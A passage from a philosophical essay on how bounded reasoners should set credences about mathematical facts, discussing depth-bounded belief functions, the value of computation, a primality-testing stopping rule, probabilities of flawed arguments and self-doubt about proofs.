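$$B_k(A) = \text{the sum of } m(E) \text{ over every } E \text{ from which she can derive } A \text{ at depth } k,$$

and the upper bound is 1 − B<sub>k</sub>(not-A), which is the total weight of the information that she cannot use to refute A.

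Depth measures how far she can reason by supposition. At depth 0, she applies simple rules to what she already has, such as inferring B from "A or B" and "not-A". At depth 1, she may also suppose that some sentence is true, then that it is false, and keep whatever follows in both cases. Each further level lets her nest one more supposition inside the others.

Suppose a bettor has glimpsed a note about a whole number N, and the claim is that N² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. She knows that the claim is true if N leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and false if N is a multiple of 6 or of 9. She is unsure what the note said.

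| What she read | Weight | Result at depth 0 | Result at depth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "N leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3" | 0.6 | None | The claim is true |
| "N is a multiple of 6 or of 9" | 0.1 | None | The claim is false |
| Nothing legible | 0.3 | None | None |

At depth 0, she cannot use either sentence, because each gives her two alternatives without telling her which one holds. Her range is 0 to 1. At depth 1, she can derive the claim from one sentence by supposing that the remainder is 1, then supposing that it is not 1 and must therefore be 2, and reaching the claim in both cases. She can refute the claim in the same way from the other sentence. Her range narrows to 0.6 to 0.9. Under a common rule for betting with ranges, she would buy a $100 ticket on the claim for less than $60, sell one for more than $90, and do neither at prices in between. The remaining width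 of 0.3 comes from the chance that she read nothing useful, and deeper reasoning won't remove it.

Even a simple tautology can have a range in this model, as Baldi and Hosni show with "p or not-p". If the agent puts a weight of 0.3 on p, 0.2 on not-p and 0.5 on no information, the lower bound is 0.5 at depth 0. At depth 1, she can derive the tautology without any information, and the lower bound rises to 1.

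Baldi and Hosni prove that greater depth never widens a range, provided that it reveals no contradiction in the agent's information. If it does reveal one, she discards the contradictory piece and shares its weight among the others in proportion to their weights. A lower bound of 0.6 that rested entirely on the discarded piece could then fall to 0.

A long calculation need not require extra depth. When an agent's information settles every basic sentence, the simple rules are enough to work out every compound one, however long the calculation. Like Garber's theory, the model therefore requires Ann to be certain of her binary product at once. It would require the same for a remote digit of π if someone wrote out the whole calculation in this form.

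The model is better suited to searches, such as the codebreaker's search for a 128-bit key. She can suppose that the first bit is 1, then that the second is 1, and so on, and each level doubles the number of cases. All her weight is on one body of information, the message and the workings of the cipher. Her range for "the first bit is 1" is therefore 0 to 1 until she reasons deeply enough to settle that bit.

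If someone offers her a ticket that pays $100 if the bit is 1, that range gives her no guidance on whether to buy it, even at $1 or $99. With her credence of one half, she should buy at $1 and refuse at $99. The range correctly reflects that she has derived nothing about the bit, but it leaves out her knowledge that the sender chose the key at random.

Baldi and Hosni also describe agents who, as they reason more deeply, divide the weight on each piece of information among more detailed cases. After enough divisions, the range shrinks to a single probability. The bettor with the note might split the illegible 0.3 evenly between the claim and its negation, which gives 0.75. She could also arrive at 0.6 or 0.9, because the rules do not say how to divide the weight.

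The bounds can also take a lot of computation. An efficient algorithm can check what follows at any fixed depth, but the agent must first assign the weights. With five basic sentences, an ordinary probability function requires 31 numbers and a standard belief function more than four billion. Baldi and Hosni's functions need even more, because they can give different weights to logically equivalent sentences. They concede that describing their bounded agent probably takes more computation than describing the ideal one, and suggest limiting the kinds of information that can be given weight.

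### Whether a remote outcome has any probability at all

The philosopher David Kinney makes the more radical suggestion that a bounded agent may be unable to tell whether an event has a probability above 0. Kinney's *Longtermism and Computational Complexity* applies this to longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future should be among our main concerns. Kinney takes longtermists to hold that if a catastrophe is possible, it could be bad enough to justify large sacrifices now to guard against it. He adds that no sacrifice is justified to prevent something impossible. Acting on both principles requires being able to tell possible catastrophes from impossible ones.

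Kinney treats a catastrophe as possible if its probability is above 0 in the agent's belief network, which is a set of claims joined by arrows. Each claim has a table that gives its probability for every combination of truth and falsehood among the claims pointing to it. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that deciding whether a claim in such a network has a probability above 0 is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it for all networks unless P equals NP.

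Computing a probability from a network can be hard even when every table in it is simple. Suppose 300 fair coin tosses feed into a long chain of claims built with "and", "or" and "not", and the last claim is that a catastrophe happens. The catastrophe's probability is at least 2<sup>−300</sup> if any combination of tosses produces it, and 0 otherwise. The agent may have to search through an astronomical number of combinations to find out which.

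Kinney concludes that we should distrust people's estimates for unprecedented catastrophes unless they come from a model that is supported by data and feasible to compute. He thinks climate science has such models, but that predictions of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence are not based on them. He thinks longtermists should spend less on forecasting and more on modelling.

In the discussion of *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*, one commenter objected that nobody forecasts with a network that is too hard to compute. Cooper's theorem covers every possible network, whereas forecasters use simple ones, so what matters is whether those predict well. Another commenter suggested that one could predict whether Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, will stay in power by starting from how long similar rulers have lasted and adjusting for present circumstances. Kinney replied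 that a network simple enough to compute might not justify the credences it produces, especially for something as complicated as intelligence. This may be true, but the doubt concerns the evidence for the model and would remain even if P equalled NP.

Other commenters thought the argument proves too much, since someone who pulls a drowning child out of a pond cannot calculate all the consequences either. Kinney answered that scepticism is appropriate when an event has never happened and nobody has a well-developed model of what would cause it, and that this is more typical of predictions about the distant future. This reply also rests more on a lack of evidence than on the difficulty of the calculation.

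Kinney considers the suggestion that an agent can ignore sufficiently small probabilities. If there is a limit to how bad an event can be, and every precaution has some minimum cost, she needs to know only whether the probability is above some threshold, say one in a million. He answers that deciding this is still NP-hard for any threshold below one half. To see why, suppose the network also contains an independent event with a probability of exactly one in a million. The probability that either this event or the original catastrophe happens is above one in a million exactly when the catastrophe has a probability above 0. But the excess may be only 2<sup>−300</sup>, which would hardly matter to any decision when losses are limited. The theorem therefore shows that an agent cannot always compare a probability with a threshold exactly, but not that her mistakes will cause large losses.

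She might also estimate the probability by running random simulations. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that this is efficient for any fixed margin of error if she has no observations to take into account. Kinney points out that no equally efficient method handles observations in every network, and that a later method by Dagum and Luby requires her to rule out probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 beforehand. Halving the margin of error also quadruples the running time. If a margin of 0.05 takes one minute, a margin of 0.0001 takes about 174 days.

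That last figure applies to probabilities near one half, where random samples vary most. Rare events need far fewer samples. At the same speed, if a catastrophe had a probability of one in 10,000, an hour of simulations would almost certainly produce at least one. Simulation can therefore rule out moderately small probabilities with fairly little computation, at least when there are no observations to take into account, but it could never distinguish 2<sup>−300</sup> from 0.

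One commenter in the discussion said that someone who cannot tell whether a claim has probability 0 would not give it a credence of 0. Kinney denied that this follows, because the person's other beliefs may imply a probability of 0, and a positive credence would then contradict them. He thought that this made wagers on tiny chances of enormous outcomes even more troubling. He also feared that if people give every conceivable catastrophe some positive credence, they will spend more and more on less and less likely ones. He admired logical induction but thought it would permit a credence of 0 just as readily. He admitted that he had no developed theory of how limits on reasoning should affect credences.

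Kinney's objection to a positive credence assumes that the right credence is the one the agent's other beliefs imply. By that standard, the codebreaker's credence of one half would also be wrong, yet it is the best guide she has, and she can defend it by citing how senders choose their keys. Someone who gives an unprecedented catastrophe a credence of one in a million needs a comparable reason for preferring that figure to one in a billion. Cooper's theorem doesn't provide such a reason, but it doesn't show that the person lacks one either.

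## When to stop calculating and act on the estimate

Nobody denies that the cost of a calculation matters to whether Savage's bettor should pay for it. Savage called some departures from his theory "inevitable, and some even laudable", and gave her refusal to overpay as his example, in a passage quoted in *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019). The views first disagree over whether the cost also matters to what she should believe.

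For Smithies, who defends omniscience as an ideal, her credence in the true digit should be 1 however much effort the calculation takes, and the effort affects only what she should do. For Hacking and Gaifman, the effort required also affects what her credence should be, but only because it affects how much of the calculation she does. If the calculation is worth the effort, she does it and her credence must then fit the result; otherwise, she has no result to fit.

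The cost of a calculation helps determine how far to take it, but the credence at each stage depends on what the reasoning has shown, and letting the cost affect it more directly would be hard to defend. Suppose two bettors can each pay $500 to calculate a digit, and neither has started. If one can win $10 and the other $1 million, only the second should pay. Until the result arrives, both should give each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1, because a larger prize is a reason to find out the digit but not evidence about what it is.

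### Good's changing probabilities

I. J. Good, the statistician who imagined the Stooge, gave the name "dynamic probability" to a credence that can change through thought alone. His main example was chess, which he had discussed with Alan Turing as a task for machines as early as 1941.

The rules of chess settle the value of every position. As *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, explains, Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one player can force a win or both can force a draw. Two ideal reasoners who cared only about winning would therefore agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move. A human player may look at a position and think she has a 70% chance of winning, then ten minutes later think the chance is 50%, even though the position hasn't changed.

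Good called a probability based on a brief look "superficial". A player can improve on it by looking a few moves ahead, giving superficial probabilities to the positions she reaches, and working backwards by a method programmers call minimax. Suppose her first option allows two replies, which would leave her with a 0.8 or 0.3 chance of winning, and her second allows two that would leave her with 0.6 or 0.5. A good opponent will choose the reply that is worse for her, so the options are worth 0.3 and 0.5. She chooses the second, and her probability of winning is now 0.5.

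A passage on the Chessprogramming wiki page about Good extends the idea to mathematics by treating the search for a proof as a tree of the same kind. If the ends of the branches are given superficial probabilities, the minimax value is the superficial probability of the theorem. This gives an estimate before anyone has found a proof, but the estimate can be poor. A proof may need all of its lemmas (the smaller results it rests on), whereas a chess opponent can choose only one reply. If a proof needs ten lemmas, each with a probability of 0.9, minimax gives the theorem 0.9. If the lemmas are independent and the theorem is true only if all of them are, its probability is about 0.35.

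Good also used dynamic probabilities to decide how far to look ahead. He called a position turbulent if a little more analysis was likely to change the estimate a lot, and quiescent otherwise. A chess player can usually stop at a quiescent position, but should look further in the middle of an exchange of queens, because the next move may turn an apparent win into a loss.

This is an instance of Good's more general rule, type II rationality, which means maximising expected utility while counting the time and effort of thinking as a loss. The ordinary rule of maximising expected utility leaves that loss out. Under Good's rule, a player may be right to choose a move that longer analysis would have shown to be a mistake, if she had good reason to think the analysis would not be worth the time.

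### The value of a computation

In work published around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this rule into a quantity that a program could estimate. Let *a* be the action that looks best now, and let *a<sub>c</sub>* be the action that will look best after a computation *c*. The value of the computation is

$$V(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[U(a_c) - U(a)\big] - \text{cost}(c),$$

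where U is the utility of an action and 𝔼 is the average over the results that the computation might have, weighted by the agent's present credences. A computation is worth doing if its value is above 0.

Suppose a bettor can take $6 in cash or a ticket that pays $10 if a remote binary digit of π is 1. She can calculate the digit for $1. With a credence of one half, she values the ticket at $5, so without calculating she should take the cash. If she calculates, she has an even chance of finding a 1 and collecting $10 or finding a 0 and taking the $6. The average is $8, which is $2 more than the cash. After the $1 cost, the computation has a net value of $1, so she should do it. If the cash were $9.50, the average would be $9.75, and the gain of 25 cents would not justify the cost. If the cash were $12, she should take it without calculating, because no result could change her choice.

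A logically omniscient agent would get a different answer. *Bounded Rationality* sets a related exercise about an agent who can turn left, turn right, or first compute which is better. If computing first lowers utility at all, one of the two turns generally has a higher expected utility than computing. The same holds for the ticket. Taking the ticket brings $10 if the digit is 1, and taking the cash brings $6 if it is 0. Calculating first brings $1 less in either case.

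This argument is sound for someone who can pick the better option without calculating. The bettor cannot follow the instruction "take the ticket if the digit is 1, and otherwise take the cash" until she knows the digit. She can take the ticket, take the cash or calculate, and calculating has the highest expected value by her own credences. *Bounded Rationality* draws the narrower lesson that the rule of maximising expected utility picks out the best act without requiring anyone to find it by computing expected utilities.

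To make their own estimates easier to compute, Russell and Wefald often treated each computation as if it were the last one before acting. This shortcut can fail when several computations are useful only together. Suppose the ticket pays $10 if two remote binary digits are equal, and each digit costs 50 cents to find. Learning one digit leaves the bettor's credence at one half, so the first computation seems worthless. Learning both would give the bettor the same $8 average as before, at a total cost of $1.

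### Nineteen tests

A bounded agent can work out exactly when to stop in the following example, which uses the primality test Rabin described. A company needs a large prime, and a supplier has sent one number. The odds that it is prime are 1 to 1,000. Using a composite number would cost the company $1 million, and each test costs one cent. If a test shows that the number is composite, the supplier will replace it with a certified prime for free. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a composite number fails each test with probability exactly 3/4, independently of the other tests, and that a prime always passes.

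After k passes, the odds that the number is composite are 1,000 × 4<sup>−k</sup> to 1. Once these odds are small, they are almost the same as the probability. The next test has a 3/4 chance of catching a composite and saving $1 million, so its expected saving is about

$$0.75 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 4^{-k} = \frac{750{,}000{,}000}{4^k}\ \text{dollars}.$$

The table uses the exact probabilities, which matter in the first two rows.

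| Passes so far | Credence that the number is composite | Expected saving from the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | $749,000 |
| 5 | 0.49 | $371,000 |
| 10 | 0.00095 | $715 |
| 15 | 0.00000093 | 70 cents |
| 18 | 0.000000015 | 1.09 cents |
| 19 | 0.0000000036 | 0.27 cents |

Another test is just worth its one-cent price after 18 passes but not after 19, so the company should stop at 19 and use the number. Looking further ahead would not change this answer, because the expected loss from using the number is then about 0.36 cents, and even a complete proof could save no more than that.

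The stopping point doesn't depend on getting a free certified prime as a replacement. If the supplier replaced each rejected number with another untested one, the company would reject about 1,000 composites for every prime. Rejecting each one would take four thirds of a test on average, so starting again would cost about $13. Subtracting that from the $1 million saved by catching a composite leaves the stopping point at 19 tests.

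This method does not work with credences of 0 and 1. If the company were certain that the number was prime, each test would have an expected saving of 0, and the company would use the number at once. If it were certain that the number was composite, every test would seem to be worth $750,000, however many the number passed, because conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1. If the number were in fact prime, the company would then keep paying for tests forever. A perfect reasoner would avoid both errors by being certain of the right answer, but the company cannot copy it without knowing that answer.

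The company's credence that the number is composite therefore needs to start at 0.999 and fall gradually as the evidence accumulates. Rounding it to 0 too early would also be expensive. After ten passes it is below one in a thousand, but stopping there would leave an expected loss of about $950.

The answer of 19 depends on the assumption that every composite passes a quarter of the time, the worst case that Rabin's theorem allows. For a random odd number of 120 digits that has passed one test, the probability that it is composite is about five in a trillion. The expected loss is then at most five millionths of a dollar, so the company should stop after the first test.

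### Deciding whether to decide

Savage suspected that a theory which allowed for the time and effort of thinking might lead to paradox. To decide whether a calculation is worth doing, an agent must estimate how much time and effort it will take and how likely it is to change her choice. Making that estimate also takes time and effort, so she could ask whether it is worth making, and then whether that question is worth asking. If each step needs an earlier one to justify it, she will never place her bet.

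The costs need not add up to much. If it takes ten cents' worth of thought to decide whether to spend a dollar, one cent's worth to decide whether to spend the ten cents, and so on, the whole series costs a little over 11 cents. But this does not explain where the estimates at any level come from.

Gaifman answered that the reasoner does not need to justify her first estimate by a further calculation. People have rough ideas of how much effort different kinds of reasoning take. They can start from these and correct them if they turn out badly. In ordinary factual reasoning, too, everyone starts from some opinions that no earlier inquiry established.

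The company's initial estimates can be rough. If it mistakenly thought that a test cost ten cents instead of one, it would stop after 17 passes. Its expected loss would then be 5.8 cents, compared with 2.4 cents for doing two more tests and using the number if it passed both, so the mistake would cost less than four cents. If it put the prior odds at 1 to 100, it would stop after 17 passes, and at 1 to 10,000, after 20. Each pass divides the value of the next test by about four, so even a tenfold error moves the stopping point by only one or two tests, and spending a dollar to improve these estimates would be a waste.

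Gaifman's answer is weaker for a problem that nobody has experience with. A mathematician who hopes to prove Goldbach's conjecture cannot say whether it will take a year or a century, and she may learn little about this until she has finished. She can base her first estimate on experience with other hard problems, but she may need it for a decision she will make only once, such as a bet tonight, and then any correction will come too late. This is an ordinary lack of evidence about how much work the problem will take, and it does not make Savage's paradox unavoidable.

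*Bounded Rationality* describes some ways to stop deliberating that take little effort. Someone who has decided to walk to the shop can carry out her intention without reconsidering it at every step, unless she learns something surprising. Habits save effort in the same way. A musician who tried to calculate the expected utility of every possible next note would probably ruin the performance. Some computer systems include a separate process that sets how precise a calculation should be and allows more effort when more is at stake. That process has to take much less time than the calculations it controls, or it will use up the time it is meant to save.

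### Choosing a whole program

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass developed a decision theory in which an agent chooses among programs instead of actions. Utility depends on both the program's output for a given input and the resources it uses to produce that output, such as time or memory. The best program has the highest expected utility over the inputs the agent might receive.

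For the company, the candidate programs could be "use the number at once", "test it up to once", "test it up to twice" and so on, with the supplier replacing any number that fails. The program with up to 19 tests has the highest expected utility, so choosing in advance leads to the same stopping point as deciding after each pass. Each program includes a stopping rule, so nothing remains to decide once it is running. However, the theory leaves out the computation needed to choose the program. That omission is reasonable if an engineer with plenty of time designs the program for a busy machine. If Savage's bettor has to choose her own program tonight, the regress starts again.

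Halpern and Pass also use the theory to explain some familiar biases. If taking in evidence requires effort, a person may reasonably stop paying attention once she is fairly confident. First impressions then count for more than later evidence. Two people with different initial opinions can also move further apart when given the same evidence, because they stop paying attention at different points. In both cases, the effort of thinking affects people's beliefs only by affecting which evidence they choose to process.

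The average over inputs is essential, because for any single number the best program just prints the right answer. An agent with logically omniscient credences who has already seen the number would choose that program. The theory can avoid this result by evaluating programs before the agent sees the number, while she is uncertain which number she will get. It can also let her be uncertain what a program will print. She then needs intermediate credences about the results of calculations, since only one output is logically possible. The fact that computation takes time and other resources does not by itself explain why those credences should have one value instead of another.

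### A limit that does not depend on cost

Another objection to Halpern and Pass's theory is that its advice changes with how much the agent loses by computing. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild discusses a dispute about whether a theory of rationality should vary in this way. Jennifer Carr complains that theories for limited agents have no principled way to choose which limits count. Under these theories, slow minds and small memories usually count as excuses, but implicit bias and delusional reasoning do not. David Thorstad replies that the limits that count are fixed features of a mind, such as the capacity of its working memory. He accepts that the same reasoning can then be rational for one person and irrational for another.

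Lopez-Wild looks for a standard that is the same for everyone but requires nothing impossible. The proposal keeps the usual Bayesian norms and adds one restriction, that some computer program could in principle produce the agent's credences. The program may use any finite amount of time and memory, so the restriction applies equally to a person, a laptop and a dog. Lopez-Wild concludes that a norm does not bind real agents if no program can satisfy it.

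The main result concerns a lottery in which every whole number has an equal chance of winning. Each number must have a probability of 0, since equal positive probabilities for infinitely many numbers would add up to more than 1. Yet the probability that some number wins is 1. Such a lottery obeys the addition rule for any finite collection of exclusive outcomes but not for an infinite one. Bruno de Finetti thought a rational person could have credences like these, but Lopez-Wild argues that no computable agent could.

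Suppose a program has to estimate the probability that the winning number is in a certain set, and it reads the description of the set piece by piece. So far it has read that the set contains every whole number from 1 to a million. The probability is 1 if the set contains all the whole numbers and 0 if it ends at a million. The program has to give a first estimate after reading a finite part of the description, and any estimate will be badly wrong for at least one of these sets. Reading further doesn't remove the problem, because the set could still end at the last number read.

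Much depends on how the program receives the set. If every set in question is either finite or leaves out only finitely many numbers, and each description is labeled with the set's kind, a program can assign credence 0 to the first kind and 1 to the second. These credences are easy to compute, although they violate the addition rule for infinite collections. Lopez-Wild defends the piece-by-piece description as the standard mathematical choice, but a real agent might well receive the simpler, labeled one.

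The restriction also ignores time, which matters more for Savage's bettor. A program can calculate the googolth digit of π in a finite number of steps, so a computable agent could have a credence of 1 in the true digit. The proposal exempts no one from that calculation and has no rule for when to stop it. Carr's objection applies to Halpern and Pass because they let the answer depend on the price of a computation, but Savage's question was about that price. If a theory's recommendation is the same whether the digit costs one cent or $500, the bettor can't use it to decide which price is worth paying.

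### Acting on 0.1 without believing it

A defender of credences of 0 and 1 can accept all the arithmetic about stopping. They can say that the bettor may act as if each digit had a chance of 0.1, and the company as if its number had a small chance of being composite, without believing it. People often act on assumptions they do not believe. An engineer may design a bridge for twice the traffic she expects, and a lawyer may assume her client's innocence in court while doubting it. Philosophers such as Michael Bratman call this "acceptance" and distinguish it from belief.

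Acceptance usually depends on the purpose. The engineer doubles the traffic to make the bridge safe, but she would not use the doubled figure to predict the income from tolls. The bettor, however, uses the same 0.1 to buy tickets, to sell them and to decide whether the calculation is worth doing. The company also revises its number by Bayes' rule every time a test comes back. In Savage's theory, a person's choices reveal her probabilities, so someone who acted on 0.1 in all these ways would have a credence of 0.1. A defender of the reply needs a different account, on which credence involves more than guiding choices and responding to evidence.

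A harder test uses a ten-sided die. Before rolling it, the bettor considers whether it will match the googolth digit of π. Even a perfect reasoner who knew the digit would have a credence of 0.1 in a match, because the die is fair. The bettor then rolls a 7, and she can see that the die matches if and only if the digit is 7. A perfect reasoner's credence would now change to 0 or 1. The bettor has learned nothing that she can use to favour a match or a mismatch, so she should accept the same odds as before. The reply implies that 0.1 was her rational credence until the die stopped rolling, and that afterwards it was only a number for her to act on.

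The same problem arises for Rabin's view that an error rate describes the procedure and not the number. Before the company runs its tests, it can believe that the procedure will very probably give the right answer. Once the answer is "prime", the claims "this answer is right" and "this number is prime" are either both true or both false. The company cannot be nearly certain of the first and have no opinion about the second without ignoring a connection it can see.

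The defender can accept these consequences without contradiction. Once the die shows a 7, what the bettor knows settles whether it matches, and the defender always claimed that the bettor's credence should follow what she knows, whether or not she can work it out. Others can still judge her beliefs by that standard, but the bettor cannot use it to set her odds or to decide whether to calculate.

The defender also has to say which number she should act on. If it is reasonable to act as if the chance were 0.1 but not as if it were 0.91, there must be a reason. The possible reasons are the ones others have given for the credence itself, such as the frequencies among computed digits or the lack of any efficient method that does better.

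## How close to 0 or 1 a credence may go when the calculation is unfinished or unchecked

The company that stopped after 19 primality tests had a credence of about four in a billion that its number was composite. That figure assumes that the testing program works. Suppose there is one chance in a million that a fault makes the program pass every number. Before the tests, the odds were 1,000 to 1 that the number was composite. After 19 passes, the odds that the number is composite and the program faulty are therefore about 1 to 1,000. The expected loss from using the number is then about $1,000, compared with a third of a cent if the program works. Running the same program again would not reduce the $1,000 figure.

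A one-in-a-million chance of an error in the reasoning hardly matters to a credence of 0.1 that a digit of π has a particular value, because it can move that credence by at most one in a million. It can matter much more when a credence is very close to 0 or 1, because the chance of an error can be much larger than the credence's distance from 0 or 1.

### When the argument may be unsound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. Let X be an event, such as a catastrophe, and let A be the claim that an argument about its probability is sound. The argument itself supplies only the probability of X given A. The overall probability is

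$$\Pr(X) = \Pr(X \mid A)\Pr(A) + \Pr(X \mid \text{not-}A)\Pr(\text{not-}A).$$

Suppose a calculation puts the probability of X at one in a billion, there is one chance in 1,000 that the calculation has a serious flaw, and X has a probability of one in 100 if it does. Then

$$\Pr(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 10^{-5}.$$

The total is about one in 100,000, or ten thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the credence would be almost the same if the calculation had given one in a trillion.

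Ord and colleagues think rough figures for these inputs are enough to show the problem, though they do not expect anyone to know them accurately. One study they cite estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill someone. From this, Ord and colleagues infer that one error in 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess for careful researchers.

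They apply the formula to a 1999 analysis of the particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. In it, physicists estimated a probability below two in a billion per year that the collider would create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. The physicists' argument had about 30 steps. If each had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It had relied on the Earth's survival so far, which is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected argument lowered the limit to one in a trillion per year.

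Some estimates are far more extreme. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, speaking about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>, and objects that the estimate is much more likely than that to be wrong. No record of past arguments could support such a figure, because even a million arguments every second since the Big Bang would total fewer than 10<sup>24</sup>.

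When a calculation gives a moderate probability, a flaw in it could just as well mean that the event is less likely as that it is more likely. But when the calculated probability is one in a billion, almost any other figure would be higher, so doubts about the calculation almost always raise the credence, just as they almost always lower a credence near 1.

The formula also applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself. Ord and colleagues suppose a 90% chance that their argument is wrong and people should take calculated probabilities at face value. If their method would raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, averaging the two estimates with weights of 90% and 10% still gives about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure.

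The least certain input is usually the probability of X if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues use one in 1,000 in their example, which gives a total of about one in a million, but one in 100 would be equally consistent with the formula. For a mathematical question, the credence held before the calculation is often a good choice. If a bettor calculates a digit of π and gets 7, with one chance in 1,000 of an error, she can use about 0.1 for the case where the result means nothing. Her credence in 7 is then about 0.9991. The company would return to a credence of 0.999 that the number is composite, which is why even a very unlikely fault in the program matters so much.

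The result of a calculation can also change the probability that the calculation was flawed, as in the company's case. Before the tests, the chance that the program was faulty was one in a million. A random number of this kind would rarely pass 19 tests unless it was prime or the program was faulty, so passing all 19 raises the chance of a fault to about one in 1,000.

A second, independent calculation helps more than repeating the first. People who compute record numbers of digits of π follow this rule, and *Records Set by y-cruncher* requires two computationally independent methods or some other means of verification. In *y-cruncher*, Yee describes a program that has set several of these records and says its error checks have allowed some attempts to survive bugs in the program itself. If two methods each had one chance in 1,000 of giving a wrong digit, and their errors were unrelated,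 both would be wrong only once in a million times, and the error would escape notice only if they also gave the same wrong digit. This figure depends on the errors being unrelated, and two programs running on the same faulty machine might fail together.

### What overconfidence costs

The squared penalty penalizes extreme credences only lightly. A logarithmic scoring rule penalizes them more heavily, with a penalty of −ln c, where c is the credence the forecaster gave to whatever turned out to be true. The table shows the average penalty under both rules for someone who states the same credence in each of many claims and is right about 99% of them.

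| Credence stated | Average logarithmic penalty | Average squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.127 | 0.01800 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.00990 |
| 0.999 | 0.070 | 0.00998 |
| 0.9999 | 0.092 | 0.01000 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.01000 |

When 99 of 100 claims are right, both rules give the best total score to a credence of 0.99, but they differ in how much they penalise a higher one. Under the logarithmic rule, stating 0.9999 instead of 0.99 lowers the total penalty on the 99 right claims by about 1 point and raises the penalty on the wrong one by 4.6 points. Under the squared rule, even complete certainty raises the average penalty per claim by only 0.0001 compared with 0.99.

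The logarithmic rule suits a gambler who divides her whole fortune between "true" and "false" on every claim, in proportion to her credences. She loses the money on the wrong side, so a single mistake at a credence of 0.9999 costs her nearly everything, and one at 1 ruins her for good. The squared rule better suits someone who bets a dollar at a time and can therefore be less careful.

A person would need a record of about 30,000 claims without an error before it began to justify a credence of 0.9999. If her real error rate were one in 10,000 or more, she would have at most a 5% chance of such a run. A run of 1,000 would not be enough, because even someone with an error rate of one in 1,000 would have a 37% chance of achieving it. Hardly any mathematician has proved 30,000 theorems. Anyone who wants to go closer to 1 than her record supports needs some other reason, such as a theorem about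 the method's error rate, and must then trust that she has applied the theorem correctly.

### Doubting one's own proof

A credence should sometimes stay below 1 even after the calculation has been finished and checked. *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* (Christensen 2007) discusses a logician who is offered a bet of her house on a theorem, T, that she has proved and checked several times. Let M be the claim that T is false and she believes it because of a mistake. She has made mistakes in simple sums before, so her credence in M should be above 0. M implies that T is false, so her credence in not-T must be at least as high as her credence in M, and her credence in T must therefore be below 1.

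The flawed-argument formula can be used to estimate how far below 1 her credence in T should be. If 1% of her checked proofs contain a serious error, and half of the theorems with faulty proofs are true anyway, her credence should be 0.995. The formula has to allow for true theorems with faulty proofs because they do occur. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. The theorem is true, though nobody proved it until 1976.

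Christensen rejects the argument for certainty that a correct proof of T also proves M false, and so lets the logician dismiss her doubts along with not-T. The same argument, he says, would entitle her to ignore the colleague who warns her about the drugged coffee. He thinks it would be irrational even for the 1% whom the drug does not affect to disregard the warning. Their proofs are correct, and he agrees that they have reasoned better than the others, but they have received the same warning and notice nothing different about their own thinking. The argument for certainty does not depend on how strong the doubt is, so he concludes that it fails for mild doubts too.

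These doubts make the logician's credences incoherent, even about matters outside logic. Suppose she gives 0.001 to not-T and 0.3 to rain tomorrow. Because not-T is impossible, "not-T or rain" is logically equivalent to "rain", so the two should have the same credence, 0.3. But not-T and rain also cannot both be true, so her credence in "not-T or rain" should be the sum, 0.301. She can meet both requirements only if she gives not-T a credence of 0.

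Christensen thinks even a perfect reasoner would have this problem, because she might not know she was perfect. Suppose she is certain of 10,000 theorems but only moderately confident in her ability to recognise theorems. She would have to conclude that she had been right 10,000 times in a row, by luck or by an ability she doubts she has. She also could not use the 10,000 theorems as evidence of that ability, just as a driver cannot show that a fuel gauge is accurate by comparing it with a fuel level read from the same gauge.

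He traces the problem to a conflict among three ideals: beliefs should respect logic, they should fit the evidence, and confidence in a conclusion should reflect confidence in the reasoning behind it. He keeps the first, coherence, as an ideal but lets the other two outweigh it, much as scientists may give up some simplicity for a better fit with the data. Conditionalization cannot handle the drugged coffee case, because a logician who starts with a credence of 1 in a theorem will keep it whatever they learn.

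Hacking's approach suggests how a bounded agent could avoid the conflict. If the logician has not fully ruled out not-T, it still counts as possible for her, and she has no reason to treat it as excluding rain. Assuming the two are independent, her credence in "not-T or rain" is 0.001 + 0.3 − 0.0003 = 0.3007. The drawback is that a proof no longer eliminates cases, as it does for Hacking and Pettigrew, but only makes them very improbable, to a degree that depends on how much she trusts it.

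Christensen considers a similar repair, in which the logician asks how probable T is given that she seems to have a proof of it. He worries that this makes the quality of her reasoning irrelevant. An excellent reasoner and a poor one might reach the same conclusion with equal confidence and have the same modest evidence about their own reliability. The repair would give them the same credence, but he thinks the excellent reasoner is more rational. He seems right about their reasoning, but it is less clear that they should accept different odds when neither can tell which of the two she is.

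There may be no general formula for how much doubt to allow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, it is not obvious what rules should settle a conflict between a person's direct evidence and her evidence that she is unreliable. A mathematician can at least start from her record of past errors, but she must still decide whether to compare her new proof with all her earlier ones or only with those of the same length that she checked as often.

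### Hypotheses that the model leaves out

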